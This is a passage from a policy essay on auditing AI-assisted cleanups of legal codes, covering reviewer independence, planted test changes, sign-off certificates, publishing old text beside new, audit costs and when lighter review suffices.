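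This is fairly encouraging for law, because an official who runs a housing program has the knowledge and a reason to care. But an official with hundreds of sections to finish by Friday may behave more like an online worker paid by the task. Reviewers should record their own view of an edit before they see the model's assessment of it, and accepting an edit should take as much effort as rejecting it. Telling reviewers that some sections contain planted changes would also help.

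### Signing off and keeping the old text

The person who signs off should have no role in the project and no stake in how many rules it removes. New Zealand's certifiers are a model, but their certificate doesn't show which provisions they compared. A more useful certificate would list how many edits of each type the auditors read, which tests they ran, what share of the planted changes they found and which disagreements they couldn't resolve. An approver could then see, for example, that the auditors had read every deletion but only a tenth of the punctuation changes.

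Some mistakes will get through anyway, so the agency should publish the old text beside the new one, with a simple way to report differences. The rule could also let the old wording prevail temporarily for doubtful edits.

### What an audit costs and who should pay

Running a model over the text is cheap. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents per paper. At that price, a pass over 1,083 sections would cost about $325. Encoding the law costs more. Han and colleagues report that the US government's Direct File tax service took $16 million and more than two years of work, though that covered a whole filing system.

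An audit mostly takes people's time. DOGE claimed that its tool cut legal work from 30 hours per section to 1.2, which would save about 31,000 hours over 1,083 sections. An audit averaging three hours per section would use about 3,200 of those hours, or a tenth. DOGE's 30-hour baseline was unrealistic, so the true saving is uncertain. If the saving is too small to cover an audit, the agency has much less reason to use the tool.

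The body that wants the rewrite should pay for the audit. Otherwise it can save money by leaving the checking to the people its mistakes would hurt. The auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the project's managers shouldn't choose the auditor. Suppliers can reasonably pay for logging and tests of their own tools.

A small city like Kingsland can't hire an outside auditor for every ordinance, but a state could run a shared audit service for its cities. Some checks cost almost nothing, such as showing the water fees to the superintendent before the vote.

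If every cleanup needed a full audit, many useful ones would never happen. Lighter review is defensible where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice and reverse. For San Francisco's report on newspaper racks, it was enough to ask the responsible department whether anyone still needed it. For a broken citation, software can confirm that the new section exists, and a person can check that it is the right one. Criminal penalties, eligibility for benefits and deadlines for appeals need the full audit, because people could lose their liberty or income before anyone noticed a mistake. Even the lightest review should include the frozen text, the log and the software's redline, because they take little effort to produce at the time and a lost prompt may be impossible to recover later.
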